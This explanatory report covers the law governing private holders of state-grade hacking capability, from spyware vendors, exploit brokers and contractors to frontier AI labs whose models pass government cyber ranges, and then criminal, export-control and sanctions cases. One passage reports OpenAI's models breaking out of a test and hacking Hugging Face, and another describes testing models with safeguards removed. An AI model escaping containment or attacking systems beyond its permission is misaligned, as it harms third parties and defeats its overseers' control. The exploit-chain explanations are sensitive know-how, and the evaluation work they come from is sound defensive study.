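# Legal precedents for private companies that hold state-grade hacking capability

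## Which private companies have held hacking capability as strong as a state's?

A few private companies can break into well-defended computer systems about as well as a national intelligence service. Some sell spyware to police forces and spy agencies. Others trade in the software flaws that spyware depends on, or build hacking tools under contract for a government. In 2026 the developers of the most capable AI models joined them, because those models can now find and exploit software flaws with little or no human help.

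State-grade hacking capability means the ability to break into well-defended systems as well as a national intelligence service can. No single body of law governs the private companies that have it. Governments and courts have used the legal tools they already had: criminal laws against hacking, export licences, sanctions, lawsuits and duties to report security flaws. Most of these rules predate AI models that can write attacks.

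### From a flaw to control of a phone

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to make it do what its owner did not allow. Most are programming mistakes that nobody noticed. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not know about or has not fixed, so installing every update does not protect against it. An exploit is code or a method that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control.

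One exploit rarely gets an attacker far into a modern phone, because the designers expect some part to fail and isolate the parts from one another. Attackers therefore build an exploit chain, in which each exploit provides the access needed for the next.

A well-documented method of attacking iPhones through three flaws in sequence came to light in August 2016. Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist in the United Arab Emirates, received text messages that promised secrets about people tortured in the country's jails and included a link. He did not tap it, but sent the messages to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, whose researchers opened the link on their own phone and watched what happened. The linked page used a flaw in the iPhone's browser to run the attacker's code, but the browser's restrictions still kept that code from reading messages or switching on the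 microphone at will. A second flaw revealed the memory address of the kernel, the core of the operating system. The code used that address and a third flaw to alter the kernel and turn off the phone's protections. It could then install Pegasus, a spyware program that gave its operator access to messages, calls, the microphone and the camera.

All three flaws were zero-days, and Apple fixed them within about ten days of learning about them. Fixing any one flaw in a chain stops the whole chain from working. Chains on desktop computers have a similar structure. In its account of preparing its model GPT-6 Astra for release, OpenAI described one that takes over the browser, escapes the sandbox (the sealed compartment in which the browser runs) and then issues commands to the computer.

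### The companies that sell access

NSO Group, an Israeli company founded in 2010, is the best known of the spyware vendors, which sell tools for secretly breaking into and monitoring phones or computers, usually to governments. NSO says it sells its Pegasus spyware only to state agencies, for use against crime and terrorism, but researchers have repeatedly found traces of Pegasus on the phones of journalists and activists.

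By 2021 NSO no longer needed targets to tap anything for it to break into their phones. Ian Beer and Samuel Groß of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, analysed an NSO exploit that arrived through Apple's iMessage as a file disguised as an animated picture. The exploit turned an obscure decoder for scanned documents into a small improvised computer inside the phone and ran the next stage of the attack on it. Beer and Groß concluded that NSO's abilities rivalled those previously thought to belong to only a handful of states.

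Exploit brokers buy exploits from the people who discover them and resell them, mostly to governments. A broker's hacking capability consists of the exploits it holds, so it need not employ highly skilled hackers. Zerodium, which opened in 2015, was unusual in publishing its prices. In 2019 it offered up to $2.5 million for a chain that would take over an Android phone without any action by the owner. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, advertised up to $20 million in 2023 for chains against iPhones and Android phones, and said that its only clients were Russian companies and agencies. These were advertised maximums and may be a poor guide to what the brokers paid.

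Defence contractors build hacking tools to order for their own government and its allies. L3Harris Trenchant, a unit of the American arms company L3Harris, supplies agencies of the United States and a few close partners. Trenchant's former general manager pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling its exploits to a Russian broker. Part of the unit began as Azimuth Security, a small firm. *The Washington Post* reported in 2021 that Azimuth had opened the locked iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers for the FBI after the bureau had failed to do so.

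### Frontier labs

The fourth kind of holder is the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They set out to build models that write and repair software, not to sell hacking, but a model that understands code well enough to fix a security flaw can often exploit it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have the fullest public test results.

Many of those results come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models before and after release. It uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must break a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". In a cyber range, it must work through a whole simulated network, linking dozens of steps across many machines and recovering when something fails.

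Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and judged it too dangerous for general release. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* describes how the company gave it only to about fifty organisations through a defensive programme, Project Glasswing. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated network built around industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office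 part of that network. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

The capability Mythos Preview showed in AISI's test was some way short of an intelligence service's. The Last Ones had weak defences, a deliberately planted way in and nobody monitoring it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

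In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's own testers (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) were less concerned that the model could find flaws than that it could exploit them. It could turn a flaw into an exploit primitive, a building block such as the power to overwrite a piece of memory, and then join primitives into a complete chain. Exploitation used to be the bottleneck because it took experts a good deal of time. Just Security puts the share of discovered vulnerabilities that have been exploited at 5 to 6 percent.

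Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating the hacking ability of its model Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) records one of their better points, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was released without the same alarm. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, still judged Mythos Preview a big jump in exploiting weaknesses in code. If a rival soon had an equally able model, that is better evidence that Anthropic was not unique than that it overstated the capability.

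In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded the faster trend.

### The newest models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 as its first model to reach "Critical", the top tier for cybersecurity on the company's own scale of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. OpenAI's description of its own model comes close to a definition of state-grade capability.

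Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tested GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real systems with no planted flaws, sorted by predicted difficulty. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the "Elite" tier.

Stronger evidence arrived on 1 December 2026. AISI had built a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range tested whether a model could find and exploit a path through a company network that had undergone threat modelling and a security design review and had no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models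 solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth run short. The median success cost about $168 in computing for the newer model and $429 for the older, and the best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to stay hard for some time. AISI also reported that the models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools instead of only applying known techniques, which it had not seen in its ranges before.

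A broker's $20 million offer is for an exploit chain that works against up-to-date phones, so it is not directly comparable with the $168. But the cost of skilled labour has helped keep state-grade capability scarce, and $168 is a small barrier.

Anthropic's newer models have not yet been tested on Zero Energy, so the two labs cannot be compared like for like. Anthropic rated Claude Mythos 5.1 and its sibling Fable 5.1 the strongest models for cyber work it had released at that point, and has since released version 5.2. The Last Ones is no longer a hard test. In *It was in the system card*, the blogger onyxdigital quotes AISI findings from July in which Claude Opus 5 finished the range in eight of ten attempts, even though it was well behind Mythos 5.1 on almost all of Anthropic's own cyber tests.

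Zero Energy's results have several limits. The range had automated security controls but no team of defenders responding to attacks. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to get lost in. A setup mistake gave them more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started without passwords but roughly in the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. AISI therefore measured how well the models could find and chain flaws on a hardened network, a skill for which it has become reasonable to compare them with a state's hackers. Zero Energy did not test whether they could stay inside a network undetected for months, which is a large part of an intelligence service's work.

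AISI also ran the models without their safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking. This is a serious limit when judging what a member of the public can do with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round the cyber restrictions, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it reserves a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for security users it has approved. The limit hardly matters to the question of who holds the capability, because the lab always has the model without its safeguards, and so would anyone who stole it.

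Attackers outside the laboratory do not yet seem to be using anything like this. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, but mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking frameworks running on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to other models (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

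### What a rule can attach to

A legal rule about any of these companies could apply to five things. The 2016 attempt to hack Mansoor's phone involved all five.

- The tool, which was Pegasus and the chain that delivered it. Export controls work this way: they ask what a program can do, and they apply before anyone has used it.
- The act of breaking in, or here of trying to, when somebody sent the text messages.
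- The customer. Citizen Lab thought the likely operator was the Emirati government, and a sale that is lawful to one buyer may be unlawful to another.
- The flaw itself. Apple could not repair the three vulnerabilities until somebody told it about them, and some states now dictate who must hear of a flaw and how soon.
- The company's tie to a government. NSO presents itself as a supplier to states, which is a different legal position from that of a criminal gang with the same code, and different again from that of a contractor working for its own country's agencies.

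The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). It makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or by exceeding one's authorised access. It separately forbids damaging computers without authorisation. The act covers practically any computer with an internet connection, and victims whose losses pass a threshold can sue under it, as WhatsApp did in the case it won against NSO.

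Frontier AI labs are an awkward fit for this list. GPT-6 Astra was not built to defeat a phone's protections, though it may be able to write a program that does, and most of its customers have no interest in hacking. The strangest difference is in who carries out the attack. With spyware, the vendor makes the tool and a customer launches the attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). No customer was involved, and no person had chosen the target.

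## Is it lawful to build, hold or sell hacking tools?

It is lawful in most cases. Criminal laws on hacking mainly punish the person who breaks into a computer, not the person who wrote or sold the program used. The CFAA does not generally make it a crime to make, own or sell an exploit. It does punish attempts and conspiracies, and federal law treats anyone who knowingly helps with a crime as guilty of it too. Under that rule, Taylor Huddleston, an Arkansas programmer, was sentenced to 33 months in prison in 2018. He had written NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, and sold it on a hackers' forum knowing that some buyers would use it to break into other people's machines. It would not have been a crime to sell the same program only to IT departments.

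A ban on hacking tools would affect security testers as well as criminals. Companies hire these testers to attack their networks and find weaknesses before criminals do, and the testers use much the same programs as the criminals. Countries that punish making or owning a hacking tool therefore also consider the tool's design or the intentions of the person who has it.

### Offences that reach the tool itself

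The most widely adopted offence of this kind comes from the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 obliges member states to criminalise producing, selling, importing or distributing devices, including computer programs, that are designed or adapted primarily for illegal access, interception, or damage to data or systems. The accused must intend that someone use the device for such an offence. Possession with the same intent is also a crime. For passwords and access codes, only the intent requirement applies.

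The word "primarily" was a compromise. The drafters considered covering only tools made exclusively for crime, but thought prosecutors would struggle to prove this about any tool. Covering every tool that could be used for crime would have included ordinary administration software. Article 6 also expressly exempts people who make or hold a tool for a purpose other than an offence, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. States may opt out of much of the article. When the United States ratified the treaty in 2006, it reserved the right not to apply the ban to tools for damaging data or disrupting systems.

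British law goes further on supply. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, in force since 2008, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or obtain an article, including a program or data, intending that someone use it for hacking. It is also an offence to supply an article believing that it is likely to be used for hacking, even without intending that use. The maximum sentence is two years.

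Section 3A has no exemption for testers, but a tester working with the owner's consent commits no hacking offence and so has no criminal use in mind. Publishing a tool is a harder case, because anyone who posts a free password-cracking program online can be fairly sure that a few of the people who download it are criminals. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance, prosecutors should consider whether the tool is widely used for legitimate purposes and whether it was sold through legitimate channels, which leaves a good deal to their judgement.

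Section 202c of Germany's Criminal Code, added in 2007, punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit those offences. Security professionals feared that it would outlaw their everyday tools, and a security company's manager and a university teacher were among those who complained to the country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court declined to take up the complaints because it thought the section posed no real risk to the complainants. It read the section as covering a program only if the author wrote or altered it in order to commit such offences and that aim shows outwardly, so a program is not covered merely because it is suitable for crime.

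An older US law uses a different test. Section 2512 of Title 18, part of the federal wiretapping statute of 1968, makes it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell or advertise a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew, or had reason to know, this about the design, but they don't have to show that anybody used the device. The maximum sentence is five years. The section exempts phone and internet companies in their normal business, and people under contract to federal, state or local government.

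In 2014, Hammad Akbar, the chief executive of a company that sold a phone app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty under section 2512 to selling and advertising an interception device. Once a buyer had installed the app on someone else's phone, it secretly passed on calls, messages and photos, and could pick up conversations near the phone. In its business plan, the company counted on customers who suspected their partners of cheating. A federal judge in Virginia fined Akbar $500,000 and sentenced him to time served.

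Section 2512 fits spyware such as StealthGenie much better than it fits exploits. An exploit may only give access to a phone, and its seller can argue that any interception is someone else's later choice.

### How the United States supervises its own suppliers

American agencies buy hacking tools from private companies on a large scale. *From Chaos to Capability*, by Bernsen and Bratus, reports that Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had $160.75 million for "cyber weapon payloads" in the 2025 fiscal year. The paper draws on budget documents and a meeting of thirty experts at Dartmouth College in October 2025.

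The government controls these suppliers largely by setting conditions for doing business with it. A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, and officials examine who owns and controls the company and look for foreign influence before granting one. Employees who handle secrets need personal clearances, and each classified contract specifies what is secret and how the company must guard it. Losing a clearance or a contract can nearly put such a company out of business, because these companies often depend on a few government customers. These conditions give the government little control over unclassified work.

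Some contractors also take part in the hacking, working beside government officials under the agency's legal authority, as Bernsen and Bratus describe. The CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective or intelligence activity, but no court has publicly ruled on how far that exemption extends to private companies. People who break in first and then hand the access to the government are in a weaker legal position. The FBI can authorise an informant to do some hacking, but it cannot promise immunity from prosecution on its own.

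The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict what American suppliers may do for foreigners. Under ITAR, the State Department licenses exports of "defence articles", the items on its munitions list, which include electronic systems and software specially designed for intelligence purposes. ITAR also covers "defence services", which include helping a foreign person to design, develop, operate or maintain a defence article. An American in a foreign office who helps to run a hacking system can be providing a defence service, even if no object crosses a border. The usual approval for such work is a technical assistance agreement, which sets out who may help whom and with what.

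Criminal punishment under ITAR requires proof that the person knew the conduct was unlawful. Without that proof, the State Department can still impose fines and export bans. The Commerce Department separately controls other kinds of intrusion software, following the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### Project Raven

The first criminal case to treat hacking as an ITAR violation concerned Americans working for the United Arab Emirates. *Prosecuting Project Raven* (Van Grack and Folio, 2021) traces the case to 2009, when the UAE hired CyberPoint, a Baltimore contractor, to help build its cyber programmes. CyberPoint recruited more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives for the work, which became known as Project Raven, and obtained a technical assistance agreement from the State Department.

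Accounts differ on how much that agreement allowed. Van Grack and Folio, both former Justice Department lawyers, rely on a Reuters investigation that found the agreement allowed collecting information from communications systems inside and outside the UAE, but not targeting Americans. In a later lawsuit, one of the project's alleged victims said CyberPoint's licences permitted only defensive work. The team first targeted members of Islamic State and later added foreign governments, reporters and human rights activists. The operators also collected some Americans' communications.

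In late 2015 the UAE moved the project to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. Three of CyberPoint's American managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, followed it for higher pay and a bigger budget. CyberPoint had repeatedly warned its staff that they could not lawfully do the same work for DarkMatter without a new agreement, but the three went ahead without one. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Proposed Charging Letter* to Baier, a court exhibit since 2023, the new team worked in the same building and used the same terminals and infrastructure as before.

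The team's main achievement was Karma, a system for breaking into iPhones through iMessage without any action by the owner. DarkMatter bought the two exploits it required from American companies. Apple's September 2016 update made the first less effective, so the team built Karma 2 around the second. HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel to Pay $1.68M*, which reprints much of the Justice Department's announcement, reports that the FBI told Apple about the second flaw in the summer of 2017. Apple fixed it that August, but phones with older software remained vulnerable. Operators used Karma to steal login credentials and then entered the targets' email, cloud and social media accounts.

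In September 2021, prosecutors charged the three men with conspiracy to violate the arms-export rules and conspiracy to commit computer and access-device fraud. The men signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, under which the government would drop the charges after three years if they kept to its terms. All three admitted the facts. Baier agreed to pay $750,000, Adams $600,000 and Gericke $335,000, as the news site Gephardt Daily reported. They also gave up their security clearances for life and accepted lifetime limits on their employment, according to a summary by George Mason University.

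None of the three went to prison, which is surprising given how clear the warnings had been. Van Grack and Folio thought the project's history had weakened the prosecution's case. If CyberPoint's staff had already been doing forbidden work under a valid agreement, the three could have argued that they believed their work for DarkMatter was equally lawful. Many colleagues had also done similar work without being charged. Van Grack and Folio expected the Justice Department to be harsher next time, since nobody in the business could now claim not to know the rule.

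They also noted that the State Department had taken no action of its own, and suggested that it might be moving away from lenient civil settlements. The department did act in 2022, but its terms were mild. Baier accepted a three-year ban on taking part in ITAR-covered transactions, without admitting or denying the allegations. The department treated the fact that it would have refused a licence for some of the work as an aggravating factor. Congress responded to the wider problem that year by limiting the jobs that former intelligence employees may take with foreign governments.

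Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist and one of the alleged targets, sued DarkMatter and the three men in Oregon in December 2021. She alleges that they used Karma to take data from her iPhone, and that this helped lead to her arrest in the UAE and to her imprisonment and torture in Saudi Arabia. The court first dismissed the case because the defendants had too little connection with the United States. Alhathloul then amended her complaint to allege that they had taken data from her phone while she was visiting there in late 2017.

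That persuaded the court, as Immergut (2025), the judge, explained in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. The alleged use of American exploits and American anonymising servers also counted towards jurisdiction. Immergut let the CFAA claims proceed but dismissed a separate claim of persecution under international law. At that stage a judge assumes that the complaint is true, so the ruling did not decide whether the hack took place. Baier (2025) filed *Defendant Marc Baier's Answer to Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* that October.

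### Peter Williams and the Russian broker

Unlike the three managers of Project Raven, who sold their skills, Peter Williams sold hacking tools that did not belong to him. Williams, an Australian, had worked for his country's signals intelligence agency from about 2007 until the mid-2010s. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he then moved to Linchpin Labs, one of the two firms that became L3Harris Trenchant. He later became Trenchant's general manager.

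Between April 2022 and August 2025, Williams used his access to Trenchant's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components that the company reserved for its government customers. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia reports in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* that he signed written contracts with a Russian broker, each with an initial price and further payments for continuing support. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million.

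Zero Day, a site run by the journalist Kim Zetter, reported prosecutors' figure of more than $2.25 million for Williams's earnings from Trenchant over the same period. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. The company opened an internal investigation and put Williams in charge of it. A subordinate lost his job over the leak while Williams stayed silent and continued stealing. He was still dealing with the broker after FBI agents had interviewed him.

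Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts the contractor's loss at $35 million. That figure seems uncertain. According to Zero Day, it comes from Williams's own remark to the FBI about what two of the tools were worth, and the court later set total restitution at $11.3 million.

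Williams was charged with theft, and the charge would have been much the same if he had stolen an unrelated trade secret, such as a paint formula. His lawyer used this as part of the argument for a lighter sentence, saying that the tools were unclassified commercial products, that the broker also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors could not show Williams knew the Russian government would get them. Judge AliKhan gave the argument limited weight, saying that stealing from a company that sells intelligence software to allied governments "necessarily implicates national security". Still, the crime depended on Trenchant owning the tools, so someone who had found the same flaws independently and sold them to the same buyer would not have committed it.

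Court papers called the buyer "Company 3", but CyberScoop reported that details read out at the plea hearing pointed to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that had advertised $20 million for phone exploits. On the day of the sentencing, the U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) named it openly. The department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and a UAE company that he had set up, probably in part to get round earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The Treasury sanctioned all three, along with four associates.

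The State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, a Russian broker of zero-day exploits, under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against profiting from stolen trade secrets. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies this as the first use of the act. The Treasury sanctioned the broker under an executive order on malicious cyber activity. The sanctions freeze any property the broker has within American jurisdiction and generally forbid Americans to do business with it. They also apply to any company in which sanctioned persons together own half or more. They cannot shut down Operation Zero, which can still trade with anyone outside the reach of American law.

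### The legal trade and its gaps

The exploit trade as a whole remains legal, and much of it doesn't involve selling an exploit. Bernsen and Bratus report that the American government often buys engineers' time under a services contract instead of a finished product. Companies such as Cellebrite sell forensic tools that let police unlock seized phones without holding the exploit.

A seller's legal risk depends heavily on how far it goes beyond selling code. Using an exploit on somebody's computer without authorisation is a crime under the CFAA, even if the aim is to pass the access to an agency. Researchers who probe software in good faith have some protection because the Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting them. But "it's a policy, not a law", as one of the Dartmouth participants put it, and a software company can still sue.

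The rules barely cover ordinary trading in exploits. A company that makes defence articles must register with the State Department even if it exports nothing, but a broker who deals in exploits outside that category needs no licence to sell them within the United States. No general American law requires the seller to tell the software's maker about the flaw, so the maker's customers can stay exposed for as long as the buyer finds the exploit useful. A broker may also sell one exploit to several buyers unless a contract promises exclusivity.

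Another gap is what buyers do after the sale. Two American companies sold DarkMatter the exploits behind Karma, and prosecutors charged three of DarkMatter's managers but neither seller. The news site The Record reports that Operation Zero does not warn the makers of the affected software and lets its customers use what they buy for any kind of attack, including ransomware. An American who sells to it now risks violating sanctions. A British researcher might instead break section 3A, if prosecutors could prove the researcher believed the exploit was likely to be used for a crime. The same sale could be legal in a country with neither kind of rule.

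## How do export controls on intrusion software work?

Unlike most criminal laws on hacking, export controls apply as soon as a company wants to send a tool abroad, even if nobody ever uses it. In 2013 a group of governments extended these controls to spyware. Security researchers soon objected that the wording also covered their work. Several governments continued to approve spyware sales that led to abuse.

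### Lists, licences and exceptions

A control list describes products, software and know-how by their technical features. A company usually needs a government licence to export anything that matches a description. The licence covers a particular sale or, less often, sales of a product to many countries. The application must describe the item and its performance, the buyer, the end user if different, and the intended use. Officials can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions, such as a ban on passing the item on.

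A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter make a sale without applying for a licence, provided the sale meets set conditions. The exporter judges whether the sale qualifies and faces penalties for getting that wrong.

Control lists always have gaps, so many governments also have a catch-all control, which lets them require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or what they will use it for. The US Commerce Department can impose this requirement by writing to a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter.

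Most countries' rules on intrusion software come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996. Its 42 participating states agree by consensus on lists of arms and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses. The arrangement has no court and issues no licences. Each state writes the lists into its own law and decides licence applications itself. When a state refuses a licence to sell a dual-use item to a non-participating country, it tells the others, but they may still approve a similar sale.

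Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. China and Israel do not, although Israel applies the arrangement's dual-use list. At least 22 states outside both Wassenaar and the EU use either the Wassenaar list or the EU's version of it, according to *Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities* (Bromley and Brockmann, 2026), a guide from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

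### What the 2013 entries cover

Lawfare traces the change to the Arab Spring. After the 2011 uprisings, reports emerged that Western companies, including Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, had supplied surveillance technology to governments that abused it. Campaigners called for limits on such exports, and in 2013 the Wassenaar states added two kinds of item to the dual-use list. Few people objected to the entry France had proposed, on systems that monitor internet traffic across a whole network, but the entries Britain had proposed on intrusion software led to a long dispute.

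To meet the definition of intrusion software, a program must be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures", such as the sandbox around a phone's browser. It must also either extract or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside.

Intrusion software itself, however, does not need a licence under these entries. They cover the things around it:

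- Entry 4.A.5 covers systems, equipment and components specially designed for the "generation, command and control, or delivery" of intrusion software.
- Entry 4.D.4 covers software specially designed for those same purposes.
- Entry 4.E.1.c covers technology, which here means technical know-how, for developing intrusion software.

The 4 stands for the list's chapter on computers, and the letters stand for equipment, software and technology.

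The control list leaves out intrusion software itself because each copy can differ from the last, and a traveller with an infected phone would unknowingly be exporting a controlled item. The definition of intrusion software also excludes some ordinary tools, such as debuggers and reverse-engineering programs. The campaign group Access Now illustrated how the controls work using catalogues and manuals from two spyware vendors, FinFisher and Hacking Team. It showed that the programs that run on a target's phone meet the definition but are not on the list, while the products that help a customer use them are listed, including even basic administration software.

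The same division applies to the 2016 attempt to hack Ahmed Mansoor's iPhone. The code that would have run on the phone was intrusion software, which entries 4.A.5 and 4.D.4 don't cover. They do cover the servers that delivered the code and the console an operator would have used to read Mansoor's messages.

It is less clear whether the controls cover exploits. An exploit that defeats a phone's protections can itself meet the definition of intrusion software, which would leave it off the control list, but an explanation of how to write one looks like technology under 4.E.1.c. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, observed that the 2013 entries implicitly covered vulnerabilities and exploits, which nobody had regulated before. Some governments say explicitly that the entries cover them. One official told Bromley and Brockmann that sending an exploit abroad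 needs a licence unless it is part of reporting a flaw, and a company that sells exploits for use in spyware understood the rule the same way. There is a separate, newer dispute over whether an AI model that writes exploits meets the definition.

### The security researchers' objections

The EU adopted the entries in 2014. The United States took much longer. On 20 May 2015 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls on dual-use items, proposed a rule that would have required a licence to export these items to any country except Canada. The rule had almost no exceptions, and BIS said it would normally refuse a licence for anything with zero-day capability.

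BIS received almost 300 comments on the proposed rule, according to the final version, published years later in the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. Many said the entries were too broad and failed to describe the items the governments had meant to control. Many also said the licensing would burden sales that improve security, and that the control on know-how could cripple legitimate research.

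The most serious complaint was about know-how. A software maker often cannot judge a flaw until it sees how an attacker would exploit it, so a researcher in Texas who reports a flaw to a company in Germany may have to explain how to write the exploit. Under the proposal, the researcher could have needed a licence to give that explanation, and the flaw would have remained open during the wait. American law also treats sharing controlled know-how with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"), so a security team with members from five countries could have needed several licences to hold a meeting. Google estimated that it would need thousands of licences, possibly tens of thousands.

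There was already some sign that the fear was justified. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because Japan's version of the entries was difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest demonstrate exploits against phones, and the phone makers then receive the details.

The US dropped its proposal and went back to the other Wassenaar states in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 they published three significant changes:

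- The old wording covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software or for "communication with" it, which could describe a good many defensive products. The new text has "command and control" instead.
- A note exempts know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it, or for "cyber incident response", which means dealing with an attack.
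- Another note exempts products that do nothing more than deliver ordinary software updates.

These changes addressed the strongest objection, but some doubts remain. SIPRI (2025) points out that the notes do not exempt penetration-testing tools, which security testers use, and that some governments seem to require licences for the more advanced ones under the entries. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* argues that the text still does not separate beneficial intrusion software from malicious software. A company told Bromley and Brockmann that it was unsure how the rules treat exploits that testers write to probe a client's defences, since this work does not always end in a report to the software's maker.

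A technical definition seems unlikely to separate testing tools from attack tools, since testers and attackers use much the same programs. Exempting every testing tool would give spyware vendors an easy way to avoid the controls. Britain published guidance in 2015 to help, and Bromley and Brockmann found in 2026 that it was still the only national guidance devoted to these three entries.

### The American rule and License Exception ACE

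BIS tried again on 21 October 2021 with an interim rule, which drew only 12 comments. It took effect on 7 March 2022, and the final version followed on 26 May. The rule adds the Wassenaar entries to the American control list for national security and counter-terrorism reasons, but allows most of the trade to continue under the new License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE).

ACE permits exports of the listed items, with restrictions that depend on the country, the kind of buyer and what the exporter knows about the intended use. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception "highly fact-specific" and useful only for a narrow subset of exports. BIS expected the rule's burden to be small. In the affected categories that already existed, American companies had made 980 shipments in 2020, worth about $39 million. Only 120, worth under $1.9 million,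 had gone to countries where the new rule would require a licence. BIS had no such figures for the new intrusion-software categories, so its estimate for those was much rougher.

### One tool and three buyers

Suppose an American company sells a penetration-testing program that builds disguised payloads, plants them on a client's machines and lets the tester direct them from a console. The payloads are intrusion software, so the program that generates and commands them matches the software entry, numbered 4D004 in the United States. A Canadian bank, a foreign police force and a company in China want to buy it. The conditions for these sales come from *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of the regulation.

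BIS does not require a licence to export items controlled on these grounds to Canada, so the company does not need ACE for the Canadian bank. It would need ACE for a bank in France, and would qualify for it.

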